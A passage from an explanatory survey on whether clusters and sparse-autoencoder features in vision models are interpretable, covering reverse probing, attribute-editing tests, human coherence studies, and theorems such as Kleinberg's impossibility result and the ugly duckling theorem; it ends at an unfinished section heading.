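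Longer training can make an embedding more useful for classification without making its clusters easier to describe. Between 400 and 800 passes through the data, DeepCluster-v2's probe accuracy rose from 74.3% to 75.2%, but its reverse-probe score fell from 70.9% to 69.4%.

Supervised models stayed well ahead of self-supervised ones, partly because of how the test was designed. The supervised models had learned to separate the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and those categories were among the attributes the reverse probe could use. Their lead shows that the self-supervised models did not fully recover ImageNet's categories, but it does not show that the self-supervised groups made less sense.

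Other kinds of label also helped explain the clusters. For MoCo-v1, adding object labels to the ImageNet categories raised the score by 2.7 points, and adding scene or material labels raised it by 2.9 points each. For SwAV, the same additions raised it by 2.4, 1.9 and 2.0 points. These models evidently grouped photos partly by setting and material. For MoCo-v3, objects added 1.5 points, scenes and materials added at most 0.3, and textures lowered the score by 0.4. True mutual information can't fall when labels are added, so the drop must come from the predictor. Differences of a few tenths of a point therefore mean little.

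SeLa requires all clusters to be the same size. In an appendix to the same study, SeLa's own 3,000 clusters had an adjusted score of 31.9%, compared with 37.4% for clusters that k-means found in the same embeddings. The equal-size rule did little harm to the embeddings, but it seems to have made the clusters harder to explain.

The relation between labels and clusters also depended on the set of photos. Laina and colleagues took reverse probes trained on ImageNet and applied them to ObjectNet, a collection designed to control for biases in ordinary photo sets. For SwAV, the probe's accuracy in predicting a photo's cluster fell from 45.7% to 17.7%. The models that supply the attributes probably also make more mistakes on ObjectNet, which would explain some of the drop.

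### Single units and several features

Reverse probing gives one score for a whole partition. Network Dissection, an earlier method introduced by Bau and colleagues in 2017, examines a network one unit at a time. It measures how much the image regions where a unit is active overlap with regions that people have outlined and labelled as objects, parts, textures and so on. If a unit's active regions overlap well with those labelled "grass", the unit is also labelled "grass".

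The method can only name categories that have been labelled. A unit that responds to something nobody has outlined gets either no name or the name of the labelled category that overlaps with it most. The method also depends on the network's units having stable meanings, which a rotation of the embedding can destroy.

Klotz and colleagues apply a similar idea to sparse features. They used labelled images from CUB, whose bird photos have 312 attributes such as "striped breast" and "brown upperparts", and COCO, which has 80 object categories. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the whole-image embeddings of CLIP and DINOv2. The types were TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka (which nests small sets of features within larger ones) and JumpReLU (which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature).

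The simplest comparison pairs each label with the one feature whose group has the highest F1 score. This fails if the autoencoder has split a concept across several features, so Klotz and colleagues match a label to a coalition of up to three:

1. List all the photos that have the label.
2. Find the feature whose group best matches the photos on the list.
3. Add that feature's group to the coalition's group, and remove its members from the list.
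4. Repeat, but stop if a new feature doesn't improve the F1 score of the coalition against the full label.

The coalition's group contains every photo that activates at least one of its features, which is a logical OR. (The formula printed for the final score has AND instead. That must be a slip, because two features that divide a concept between them would then have no photos in common.)

For the second step, Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision, the share of a group's members that have the label:

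F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

An example with the label "dog", which applies to photos {4, 8, 9, 10}, shows why. Suppose one feature is active for all dogs and all beaches, {1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10}, another for dogs outdoors, {4, 8}, and a third for dogs indoors, {9, 10}. The broad feature has an F1 score of 0.73 and each narrow one 0.67. If the procedure chooses by F1, it picks the broad feature and stops, because every dog is covered, but the group includes three photos without dogs. The F₀.₅ score is 0.63 for the broad feature and 0.83 for each narrow one, so a procedure that uses it picks one narrow feature, adds the other and ends with exactly the four dog photos.

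Coalitions consistently matched the labels better than single features did, and they were usually small. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features, half of the coalitions for bird attributes contained five or fewer. Adding the features with the highest individual scores worked much worse. For Matryoshka on COCO, ten features chosen this way scored 0.08 from a pool of 256 features and 0.16 from a pool of 2,048, while the coalition procedure scored 0.34 and 0.40.

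When there are more features, a label is more likely to match one by chance. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect using an untrained autoencoder with random parameters. Its matching score rose steadily as the number of features increased from 128 to 4,096, for both collections and both models. They subtract this baseline from the trained autoencoder's score, much as adjusted mutual information subtracts the score of random partitions. Even the best autoencoders scored well below ordinary probes trained on the embeddings, so individual features and small coalitions capture only some of the labelled information in the embeddings.

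### Changing one attribute at a time

Klotz and colleagues tested whether a matched feature responds to the attribute itself or only to its usual surroundings by making pairs of pictures meant to differ in exactly one attribute. For birds, they gave an image-editing model a photo and a second picture showing the desired attribute, and the model changed, for example, a plain breast into a spotted one. For COCO, the model removed all instances of one object, such as an umbrella, and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

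Checks by a classifier and by people left 2,933 of 3,063 bird pairs and 2,534 of 9,000 COCO pairs. People checked every COCO pair that was kept, but only the bird pairs that the classifier had flagged. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected about a tenth of the unflagged bird pairs.

The test takes the coalition matched to each attribute and counts it as on if any of its features is active. For each pair, the response is +1 if the coalition switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The score, called TAPAScore (targeted attribute perturbation alignment score), is

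TAPAScore = average response for the added attribute − average response for the removed attribute

Suppose 100 pairs change a plain breast into a spotted one. The "spotted" coalition switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, an average change of 0.35. The "plain" coalition switches off in 30 and on in 10, an average change of −0.20. The score is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, out of a maximum of 2. On COCO, where objects are only removed, the maximum is 1. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on both collections.

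Adding features often improved the match with the labels but weakened the response to the edits. The table shows this for CLIP, with coalitions of up to three features.

| Autoencoder | Birds: number of features with the best match | Birds: response to edits as features are added | COCO: response to edits as features are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then falls |
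| BatchTopK | 512 | Closely follows the match | Rises, then falls |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Closely follows the match | Best at 2,048, but lower overall |

On COCO, the match improved with size for all four types and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. The conflict between the two scores is therefore clear for TopK on birds and for three of the four types on COCO. With DINOv2, the conflict was milder and Matryoshka's response on birds was strongest at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes as the best compromise. The CLIP results support this recommendation better than the DINOv2 results do.

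The conflict probably arises because a larger set contains more features that happen to respond to an attribute's usual surroundings. Such a feature matches the label well in ordinary photos, where the surroundings and the attribute occur together, but it doesn't respond when an edit changes the attribute alone. Across all types and sizes, autoencoders with better matches tended to respond better to edits on birds, but on COCO the correlation was close to zero for coalitions and negative for single features.

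Klotz and colleagues also checked attributes that an edit should not have changed. The coalitions for those attributes still switched on or off in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on birds. The figure for birds is a substantial amount of unintended change, although the paper describes these rates as low. Faulty edits may explain some of the switching.

### Where label agreement misleads

A low score can mean that the labels omit a distinction that the clusters capture. Reverse probing found pairs of clusters that shared an ImageNet category but differed in ways people can easily see, such as flying and perched birds, whole and cut fruit, and peacocks with open and closed tails. Two clusters both contained photos labelled "hockey puck" but looked very different, and the presence of people distinguished them. Laina and colleagues thought that separating these two perhaps fitted human intuition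 better than putting them in one category.

The penalty for such groups depends on the measure. A cluster of perched birds of a single species, like the beach volleyball cluster, scores lower only on measures such as F1 or adjusted mutual information. A cluster of perched birds of fifty species also has low purity, though a person could check it just as easily.

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability* offers indirect evidence that models share groups of this kind. Laina and colleagues measured an adjusted mutual information of 40.7% between 3,000 SeLa clusters and ImageNet's categories, and 37.3% between 3,000 clusters of MoCo embeddings and the same categories. The two sets of clusters agreed more closely with each other, at 44.0%, although the training methods differ. This agreement may reflect real structure that ImageNet's labels leave out, or a shared bias, for example towards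 colour or background.

Mismatches between classes and clusters are common outside vision too. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) criticises the use of labels from classification datasets as the correct answer for clustering. In one of its two artificial datasets, items with the same label lie far apart and should form separate clusters. In the other, two labels cover a single dense cloud of points. An algorithm that clustered either dataset correctly would score lower against the labels. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) found that, in a dataset with six classes, labels from a clustering algorithm fitted the structure of the data considerably better than the class labels did. Strehl similarly considers the categories of the Yahoo! directory a useful standard for grouping web pages, but certainly not the best possible grouping.

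For the attribute "orange upperparts", three of the four CUB photos that most strongly activated the matched coalition showed birds without that label, whose orange was on their underparts. The coalition apparently captured the colour but not its position, so a person would find the group coherent under a simpler name. Errors in the labels cause further problems. For "striped breast", one of the top photos showed a striped bird that the annotators had plainly mislabelled.

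A feature can also match a label without representing the labelled object. Klotz and colleagues matched COCO's label "sports ball" to a feature of a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 features. The four photos that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but only two clearly contained a ball. The feature seems to respond to tennis in general, and it matches the label because tennis photos often include balls. The COCO pairs are designed to test this by removing the ball from such a photo and leaving the court and player in place, which would show whether the feature responds to the ball or to the rest of the scene.

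That test covers only concepts that someone has labelled. A feature that matches no label never enters a coalition, so it affects neither the matching score nor TAPAScore. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features record low-level or background information that the annotations don't name but that is still important to the model's representation.

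## Whether people can learn, name and locate the groups

A group that matches no label can still make sense to people, and researchers can test this by showing people its members. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) measures interpretability by human judgment because, for many everyday categories, nobody can state conditions that all the members, and nothing else, satisfy.

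### Recognising new members

In 2020, Laina and colleagues ran their coherence test on two sets of 3,000 clusters of ImageNet photos. One set came from SeLa and the other from k-means on the embeddings of MoCo, which does not learn to cluster. In the test, people see ten members of a cluster and pick which of two new photos also belongs to it.

The researchers sorted the clusters into seven bands of entropy purity and picked ten clusters from each band. Each cluster had 20 tasks, and three people answered each task, so each band's score is based on 600 answers. The whole study, including the tests with descriptions, had about 12,000 tasks and a reported 25,829 participants. Participants gave about 1.4 answers each on average, so few can have learned a cluster through practice.

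The wrong candidate, or outsider, was either a random photo from outside the cluster or a photo from the nearest cluster (the one with the closest average embedding). The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Entropy purity | SeLa, random outsider | MoCo, random outsider | SeLa, outsider from nearest cluster | MoCo, outsider from nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 89.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
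| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 |

When the outsiders were chosen at random, people recognised members of most clusters almost as reliably as members of 20 selected ImageNet categories, such as zebra and geyser, for which they scored 99.0%. They had much difficulty only with the least pure clusters. They had no difficulty with a cluster of babies, although its purity was intermediate. ImageNet has no category for babies, and the most common label in that cluster was "bassinet".

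The MoCo clusters did about as well as the SeLa clusters, and clearly better in the lowest band. A network can therefore yield groups that people recognise without learning to form groups, because k-means can find them afterwards in an ordinary embedding. The two sets of clusters also resembled each other more than either resembled ImageNet's categories, and not just because both had 3,000 clusters. When Laina and colleagues divided the MoCo embeddings into 1,000 clusters, those clusters still had higher adjusted mutual information with SeLa's clusters (46.4%) than with ImageNet's categories (39.5%).

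### The theme and the boundary

The scores fall sharply when the outsider comes from the nearest cluster. If a person knows the answer in a share k of the tasks and guesses in the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 98% then means people knew the answer in 96% of the tasks. With outsiders from the nearest cluster, both methods average about 64% over the seven bands, which means people knew the answer in fewer than 30% of the tasks.

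People evidently grasp the theme of a cluster but not its boundary. Suppose a model divides beach photos into two clusters by a slight difference in camera angle. Someone who looks at ten photos from the first cluster will think "beaches" and, when asked which of two new photos belongs with them, will always choose a beach over a street. If both new photos show beaches, one from each cluster, that person can only guess.

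The boundary between two clusters may be arbitrary, or it may follow a real difference that people fail to notice. Laina and colleagues favour the first explanation, since there are three times as many clusters (3,000) as ImageNet categories, and the nearest cluster often showed a very similar or identical concept. SeLa's requirement that clusters be equal in size can't be the main cause, because scores fell just as far for the MoCo clusters, which have no such rule. But some boundaries must be visible, since people scored 72% and 75% in the purest band. Both methods tended to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings and activity instead of by breed, and a person could notice some of these differences.

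Participants also agreed with each other more when the outsiders were random than when they came from the nearest cluster. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 when people always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. With random outsiders, it was at least 0.86 in every band above a purity of 0.4. With outsiders from the nearest cluster, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.52. People working independently would therefore agree that a cluster shows beaches, but would often disagree about whether a particular beach photo belongs in it.

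A test without participants supports the same conclusion. Laina and colleagues wrote a program that produced a short description of each SeLa cluster, entered it into an image search engine and downloaded ten images. The network put only 7.9% of these images in the cluster that the description came from. But when the program paired each image with one found for a different cluster, the network rated the correct image as more likely to belong 91.2% of the time. Poor descriptions and unusual web images partly explain the 7.9% figure. Even so, a description that conveys the theme well enough to rule out a random alternative rarely identifies the exact cluster.

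Single units of a network show a similar gap. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine models. Participants saw the nine images that activated a unit most strongly and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right about 80% of the time when the new images also came from the two extremes.

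For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images but kept the same examples. Accuracy dropped steeply even when the correct image was at the 99th percentile of activation. The activations tapered off smoothly, so the weaker images are unlikely to have belonged to a separate theme. The units that people understood best in the easy test were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder one. A high score on a group's obvious members is therefore weak evidence that people would judge its doubtful members correctly.

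### Right answers from uninformative examples

The test that Zimmermann and colleagues used has a flaw that raises participants' scores. The test comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Participants in that study chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing real photos as examples and 82% after seeing synthetic images designed to activate the unit. Without examples, their accuracy was close to chance. Scores tended to improve when the examples included images that barely activated the unit, and three participants said those images were important to their decisions.

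In Colin and colleagues' control with uninformative examples, people still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer. If the weakly activating examples and one of the candidates both show corn, a person can reject that candidate without knowing what the unit detects.

Colin and colleagues argue that this shortcut can change which model looks more interpretable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%. They subtract each model's baseline, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for the vision transformer. Another possible correction assumes that people use the shortcut only when the strongly activating examples don't help. The share of trials in which those examples helped is then (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline), or about 0.57 for both models. The control therefore shows that the original ranking is unreliable, but it doesn't establish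 the opposite ranking.

The 2020 coherence test largely avoids this problem because it shows no examples of non-members. The scores near 55% for the least pure clusters also suggest that the format gives people no large hidden advantage, at least when the two candidates are similar. Laina and colleagues did not run the matching control, which would replace the ten members with ten unrelated photos, so the exact baseline is unknown. The scores above 94% have a more serious weakness, which is that a random outsider is easy to reject. People can sometimes choose correctly from a rough resemblance to the ten examples, for instance in colour or setting.

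### Naming a group

When Laina and colleagues tested describability with descriptions written by people, participants chose correctly 94% to 99% of the time in the bands above a purity of 0.4. In the lowest band, they scored 84.2% for SeLa and 78.3% for MoCo. Participants usually scored slightly lower with descriptions than with examples. The same was true for ImageNet, where they scored 95.6% with the official category names and 99.0% with examples. The main exception was SeLa's lowest band, where they scored 12 points higher with descriptions, partly because of clusters like the one of blurry photos. There are no describability scores for outsiders from the nearest cluster, so these results concern only the theme.

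The automatic descriptions did nearly as well, with 91% to 99% above a purity of 0.4. To produce them, a captioning model first describes every photo. The program then chooses, from the captions in a cluster, the caption s that minimises

(average distance from s to the cluster's other captions) − (average distance from s to captions from other clusters)

A vague caption such as "organism" might be 0.4 away from both its own cluster's captions and the rest, for a difference of 0. A caption such as "dogs playing in the grass" might be 0.3 away from its own cluster's captions and 0.8 from the rest, for a difference of −0.5, so the program would choose it over "organism".

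The 3,000 SeLa clusters nevertheless received only 2,136 different descriptions, and 27 clusters share "biological species perched on a branch". The captioning model is also geared towards objects, so it misses groups based on something else, such as material or shape. It described a cluster of felt materials as a tennis ball and a cluster of black circles as a cup of coffee. Benou and Riklin Raviv warn of a similar error with sparse features, where a feature that responds to licence plates is named "car" because cars surround the plates. Their naming method therefore compares candidate names with the patches where a feature is active rather than with the whole photo.

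People can name a feature correctly and still misjudge which images activate it. In Chiaburu and colleagues' user study, most participants identified "branches" and "water", but they found it much harder to predict how strongly new images would activate these features. Six of the twenty test images did not activate the feature. Only seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these six, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions. With so few participants and only two features, this is slight evidence, but it is consistent with people learning a feature's theme without learning its boundary. Someone who thinks of a feature simply as "water" may include kinds of water that don't activate it.

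Most of these tests force people to choose even when they see no pattern. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study that let people report seeing none. Its 72 participants were asked to pick the image that did not belong among five, or answer "None". They also chose another member to go with four examples, and named a group in one or two words or wrote "no pattern".

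### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues removed the two candidates so that participants could not win by elimination. They compared six vision transformers: two supervised models (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B), DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's last-layer patch embeddings, which gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others.

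To choose comparable features, they took one photo from each of 559 broad categories in ImageNet and selected the three features that mattered most to a linear classifier's prediction of its category. Participants learned about a feature from a synthetic image that strongly activated it, nine real photos, and heatmaps of where it was active in those photos. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photo. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed attention checks.

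The click score runs from 0 to 100, with chance at 50. Colin and colleagues calculated it first with heatmaps from RISE, which covers random parts of an image to find which parts the feature depends on, and then again with a different method, HSIC. They scored each description by using CLIP to measure how well it fitted the most active parts of the nine photos. Random descriptions would score about 0.19. They also used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

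| Model | Clicks, RISE heatmaps | Clicks, HSIC heatmaps | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
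| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All the scores are above chance, so people understood every model's features to some extent. The supervised model, ViT-B, beat the four other models of its size on clicks, fit and agreement. CLIP judged the descriptions despite being one of the models tested, but ViT-B still came first among the models of its size with six other judges.

ViT-B's lead in the clicking task depends heavily on the heatmap method. It is 6.4 points over DINOv3 with RISE but only 1.4 with HSIC, and ViT-S drops below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The large deficits of DINOv2 and SigLIP are more certain. Colin and colleagues selected features that were useful for naming ImageNet categories, which may also help the supervised models. Training on labelled categories probably encourages such features, whereas a self-supervised model might have clear features for materials or lighting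 that this selection would miss.

The result also depends on the autoencoders. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in the new set, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the unmatched features changed the click scores by at most 3.3 points, so the scores for whole models are fairly stable even though many individual features are not. The study covers one layer per model and, with few exceptions, one model size, so earlier layers and larger networks may behave differently.

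### What makes features easier to understand

How easy a model's features were to understand did not correlate significantly with the model's performance on other tasks, but the study covered only six models and could have missed a real relation. The estimated correlations were all negative for classification and for labelling the parts of an image, from −0.48 to −0.77, and close to zero for telling whether two patches belong to the same object. Colin and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the negative correlations are also compatible with a fairly strong one.

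Locality, the degree to which a feature is active in only a small part of an image, was a much better predictor. Colin and colleagues measured it from the n values in a heatmap:

H = (√n − sum of the values / √(sum of their squares)) / (√n − 1)

On a grid of 100 squares, H is (10 − 2)/9 = 0.89 for a feature that is equally active in four squares, and (10 − 8)/9 = 0.22 for one that is equally active in 64. A model's average locality correlated at 0.91 with its click score, 0.99 with the fit of the descriptions and 0.82 with the agreement between them. This makes sense, because it is easier to point at and name a feature that covers one wheel than one that covers most of a street, where people have to guess what the active parts share. Colin and colleagues note that DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why people found its features easier to locate than DINOv2's.

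The other predictor was how well a model's similarities matched human judgements about broad categories, for example whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. On one collection of such judgements, this agreement correlated with the three measures at 0.84 to 0.85. On a second collection, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 and not significant. Agreement with people about fine differences, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict the scores.

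Even the strong correlations need some caution. Colin and colleagues describe them as rank correlations, and with six models, a correlation must be at least 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. Two of the three results for locality reach that threshold, but none of those for broad categories do. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that models with more local features may also match human categories better, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

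### Impressions of clarity

Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but their descriptions of those features agreed the least. They were apparently describing something they saw in the examples, but different people saw different things. If participants had only rated how clear the features seemed, DINOv2 would have ranked first.

Researchers still collect such impressions, and some add a control. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), participants choose the clearer of two sets of ten image patches. In one version of the question, the patches in one set each come from a different, randomly chosen unit. That set should have no theme, so the question tests whether participants can tell a real group from an accidental one.

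Human tests are expensive, which is a major reason to look for substitutes. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, an older network, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared an automatic measure, the monosemanticity score, with human judgment. In 1,000 questions, 71 people chose which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. The images in each set strongly activated a different feature or unit. The majority chose the set with the higher score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8.

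This result does not support the version of the score that Chiaburu and colleagues used, which penalises features that are rarely active. The 2025 paper prints the same formula but reports a score of 0.9 for a feature that responds to close-ups of koalas, which is active too rarely to reach 0.9 under that formula. The score in the human study was presumably a true weighted average, without this penalty. Participants also saw only strongly activating images, so their agreement concerns how alike a feature's clearest examples look, not which weaker examples belong with them.

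## Whether there is one right grouping

Tests with people can show that a group makes sense, but people might find a different division of the same photos just as clear. The ten example photos can be divided in at least four ways, assuming that the dogs are brown and the sofa is tan:

| Criterion | Groups |
|---|---|
| Place | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9, 10} |
| Main subject | {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6, 7}, {4, 8, 9, 10} |
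| Main colour | Warm {1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 10}, grey {5, 7, 8}, dark {6} |
| Photographic style | Wide views {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7}, whole animals {4, 8, 9}, close-up {10} |

Each division is consistent, and anyone who knew the criterion could sort an eleventh photo. The ten photos form 45 pairs. Four pairs are grouped together in every row (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 5 and 7), and twelve never are, so the photos do limit which groupings are sensible. But for the other 29 pairs, which are most of the total, the grouping depends on the criterion.

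Three theorems make this point more generally. They concern similarity, clustering and the coordinates of an embedding, and each depends on its own assumptions.

### Counting shared properties

The number of properties two photos share does not measure how similar they are if every possible property counts equally. This follows from the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe published in 1969.

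Suppose that belonging to any particular group of photos counts as a property. Ten photos can form 1,023 non-empty groups. A group that contains both the noon beach and the sunset beach can include or omit each of the other eight photos, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such groups. Another 512 groups contain just one of the two beaches, 256 for each. The two photos therefore share 256 of the 768 properties that at least one of them has, or a third. The same calculation holds for every pair, so by this measure the noon beach is as similar to the close-up of a dog's face as it is to the sunset beach.

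Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, separates the argument into three premises:

1. Any two things that differ at all satisfy the same number of possible predicates, where a predicate is anything that one could say of a thing.
2. Every predicate corresponds to a property.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many they don't.

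The first premise is close to a mathematical fact, so most replies reject one of the others. Some philosophers deny that an artificial predicate such as "is a beach or a dog's face" corresponds to a real property. Blumson argues that this often fails to help. David Armstrong's version, for instance, leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two things resemble each other. Blumson instead rejects the third premise and weights properties by how natural or important they are, so "shows a beach" would count for more than "is photo 1, 6 or 10".

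The theorem rules out a measure of similarity that treats all properties equally. A network can still represent two beaches as similar, because its design, training task and data give some properties more weight than others, which counting properties alone cannot do.

Choosing a short list of basic properties doesn't remove the problem, because the same information can be described in different terms. Suppose a program records only whether each photo shows a beach and whether it shows a dog. Photo 4 (beach, dog) differs from photo 8 (no beach, dog) in one answer and from photo 5 (no beach, no dog) in two. The program could instead record "beach" and "match", where "match" is yes if the answers for beach and dog are the same. Photo 4 then becomes yes and yes, photo 5 no and yes, and photo 8 no and no. Photo 4 is now closer to photo 5 than to photo 8, even though photos 4 and 8 both show dogs.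 No information has been lost, because "dog" can be worked out from "beach" and "match".

*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the ugly duckling as one case of a relativity that comes from logic and language. Another case is Nelson Goodman's "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Match" seems just as contrived to a person, but a network may well store information in this form. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, for example, colour depended on the product of two numbers in the embedding.

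### From distances to groups

Even if everyone agrees how far apart the photos are, a method still has to turn the distances into groups. Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no method can do this for every table of distances while meeting three conditions:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- **Richness:** every possible partition is the result for some table of distances.
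- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow.

Three photos are enough to show the conflict. Richness requires that some set of distances put photos 1, 2 and 5 in separate groups. Suppose this happens when all three distances are 1. All the distances are then between groups, so consistency requires the photos to stay separate whenever every distance is 1 or more. Richness also requires that some set of distances put photos 1 and 2 together, say 0.2 between them and 1 from each to photo 5. Multiplying these distances by 5 gives 1, 5 and 5. Scale invariance requires photos 1 and 2 to stay together, but consistency requires them to be separate. The argument works for any other starting distances and for any larger number of photos.

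Methods can meet any two of the conditions. Single linkage, for example, starts with every photo on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest members. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. The theorem therefore doesn't show that clustering is impossible or that all partitions are equally good.

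Consistency is the easiest condition to dispute. If some distances within a group shrink much more than others, the group can break into two tight clumps, and a sensible method should be free to separate them. Kleinberg showed that a method can meet slightly weaker versions of all the conditions at once. Another response is to produce a tree of nested groups instead of one partition. Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli proved in 2010 that, among methods that produce such trees, only single linkage meets three similar conditions.

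A tree can include both coarse and fine groups, but it can't combine different criteria. The beach group {1, 2, 3, 4} and the dog group {4, 8, 9, 10} share photo 4, and neither contains the other, so no tree can include both.

### Separating the factors

An embedding could in principle keep several criteria by giving each its own number, such as one for brightness and one for the camera's distance from the subject. Researchers call this a disentangled representation. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unlabelled data alone is not enough to identify these factors.

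Suppose that brightness b and distance d vary independently and that each follows the same bell curve, centred on zero. Define two mixtures:

u = (b + d)/√2 and v = (b − d)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as brightness b and distance d. A program that generates photos from u and v can first convert them back to b and d, so it produces the same photos, with the same frequencies, as a program that starts from b and d. Nobody can therefore tell from unlabelled photos, however many there are, which pair is the original. But the two pairs give different groups, since dividing the photos at b = 0 separates bright from dark, while dividing at u = 0 separates them by a mixture of brightness and distance. For independent factors with other distributions, the proof converts each factor to a bell curve, rotates the results and converts them back.

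The earlier rotation argument applied to training tasks that depend only on similarities between embeddings, whereas this theorem covers any method that uses only the distribution of the images, unless the method makes further assumptions about the factors or the model. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies the result to sparse autoencoders, whose features are not guaranteed to correspond to the underlying concepts without built-in assumptions that match how the data arose. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

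The main reply is that the world provides more information than separate photos do. When a cloud passes during a video, b changes between frames and d does not, while u and v both change. A learning method that favors descriptions in which few numbers change at a time will therefore select b and d. Movement can identify groups in a similar way, as it does for Spelke segments, and co-occurrence can supply the weights that counting properties does not.

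These sources of information also favour particular criteria for grouping. Isola and colleagues' photo network learned from pictures taken near each other, which favours grouping by place. Training on copies with distorted colours makes grouping by colour less likely. Patterns in the world can therefore favour one grouping, but people still decide which patterns the learner uses.

### The number of groups

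People using k-means have to choose the number of clusters, and they can't do this just by minimising the error, because more clusters almost always reduce it. For the ten two-number embeddings used earlier to explain sparse features, the error, measured as the total squared distance from the photos to their cluster centres, is 34.9 with one cluster, 10.6 with two, 1.9 with three, 0.9 with four and zero with five. A common rule of thumb is to stop where the improvement slows sharply, which here gives three clusters that group the photos by place.

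This rule depends on how the embedding is scaled. If the second number, which represents "dog", is multiplied by four, grouping by subject gives the best three clusters, with an error of 20.5 against 24.4 for grouping by place. The rule can suggest a number only for a given choice of distances.

Sparse autoencoders require a similar choice of how many features to learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be broken down further. They studied language models, mainly using eight GPT-2 autoencoders that ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

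Leask and colleagues first inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller autoencoders had missed information. Other features repeated what the smaller autoencoders already contained. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one, and found that many features broke down into simpler parts. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

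Leask and colleagues illustrate the choice with images of three shapes in three colours. A small autoencoder can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, with only one active. Both describe the images perfectly, but the larger set is sparser. A person would recognise the groups "blue", "square" and "blue square" equally well, so tests with people could not show which set is better. Leask and colleagues call the number of features a subjective choice and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

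### The same data, different features

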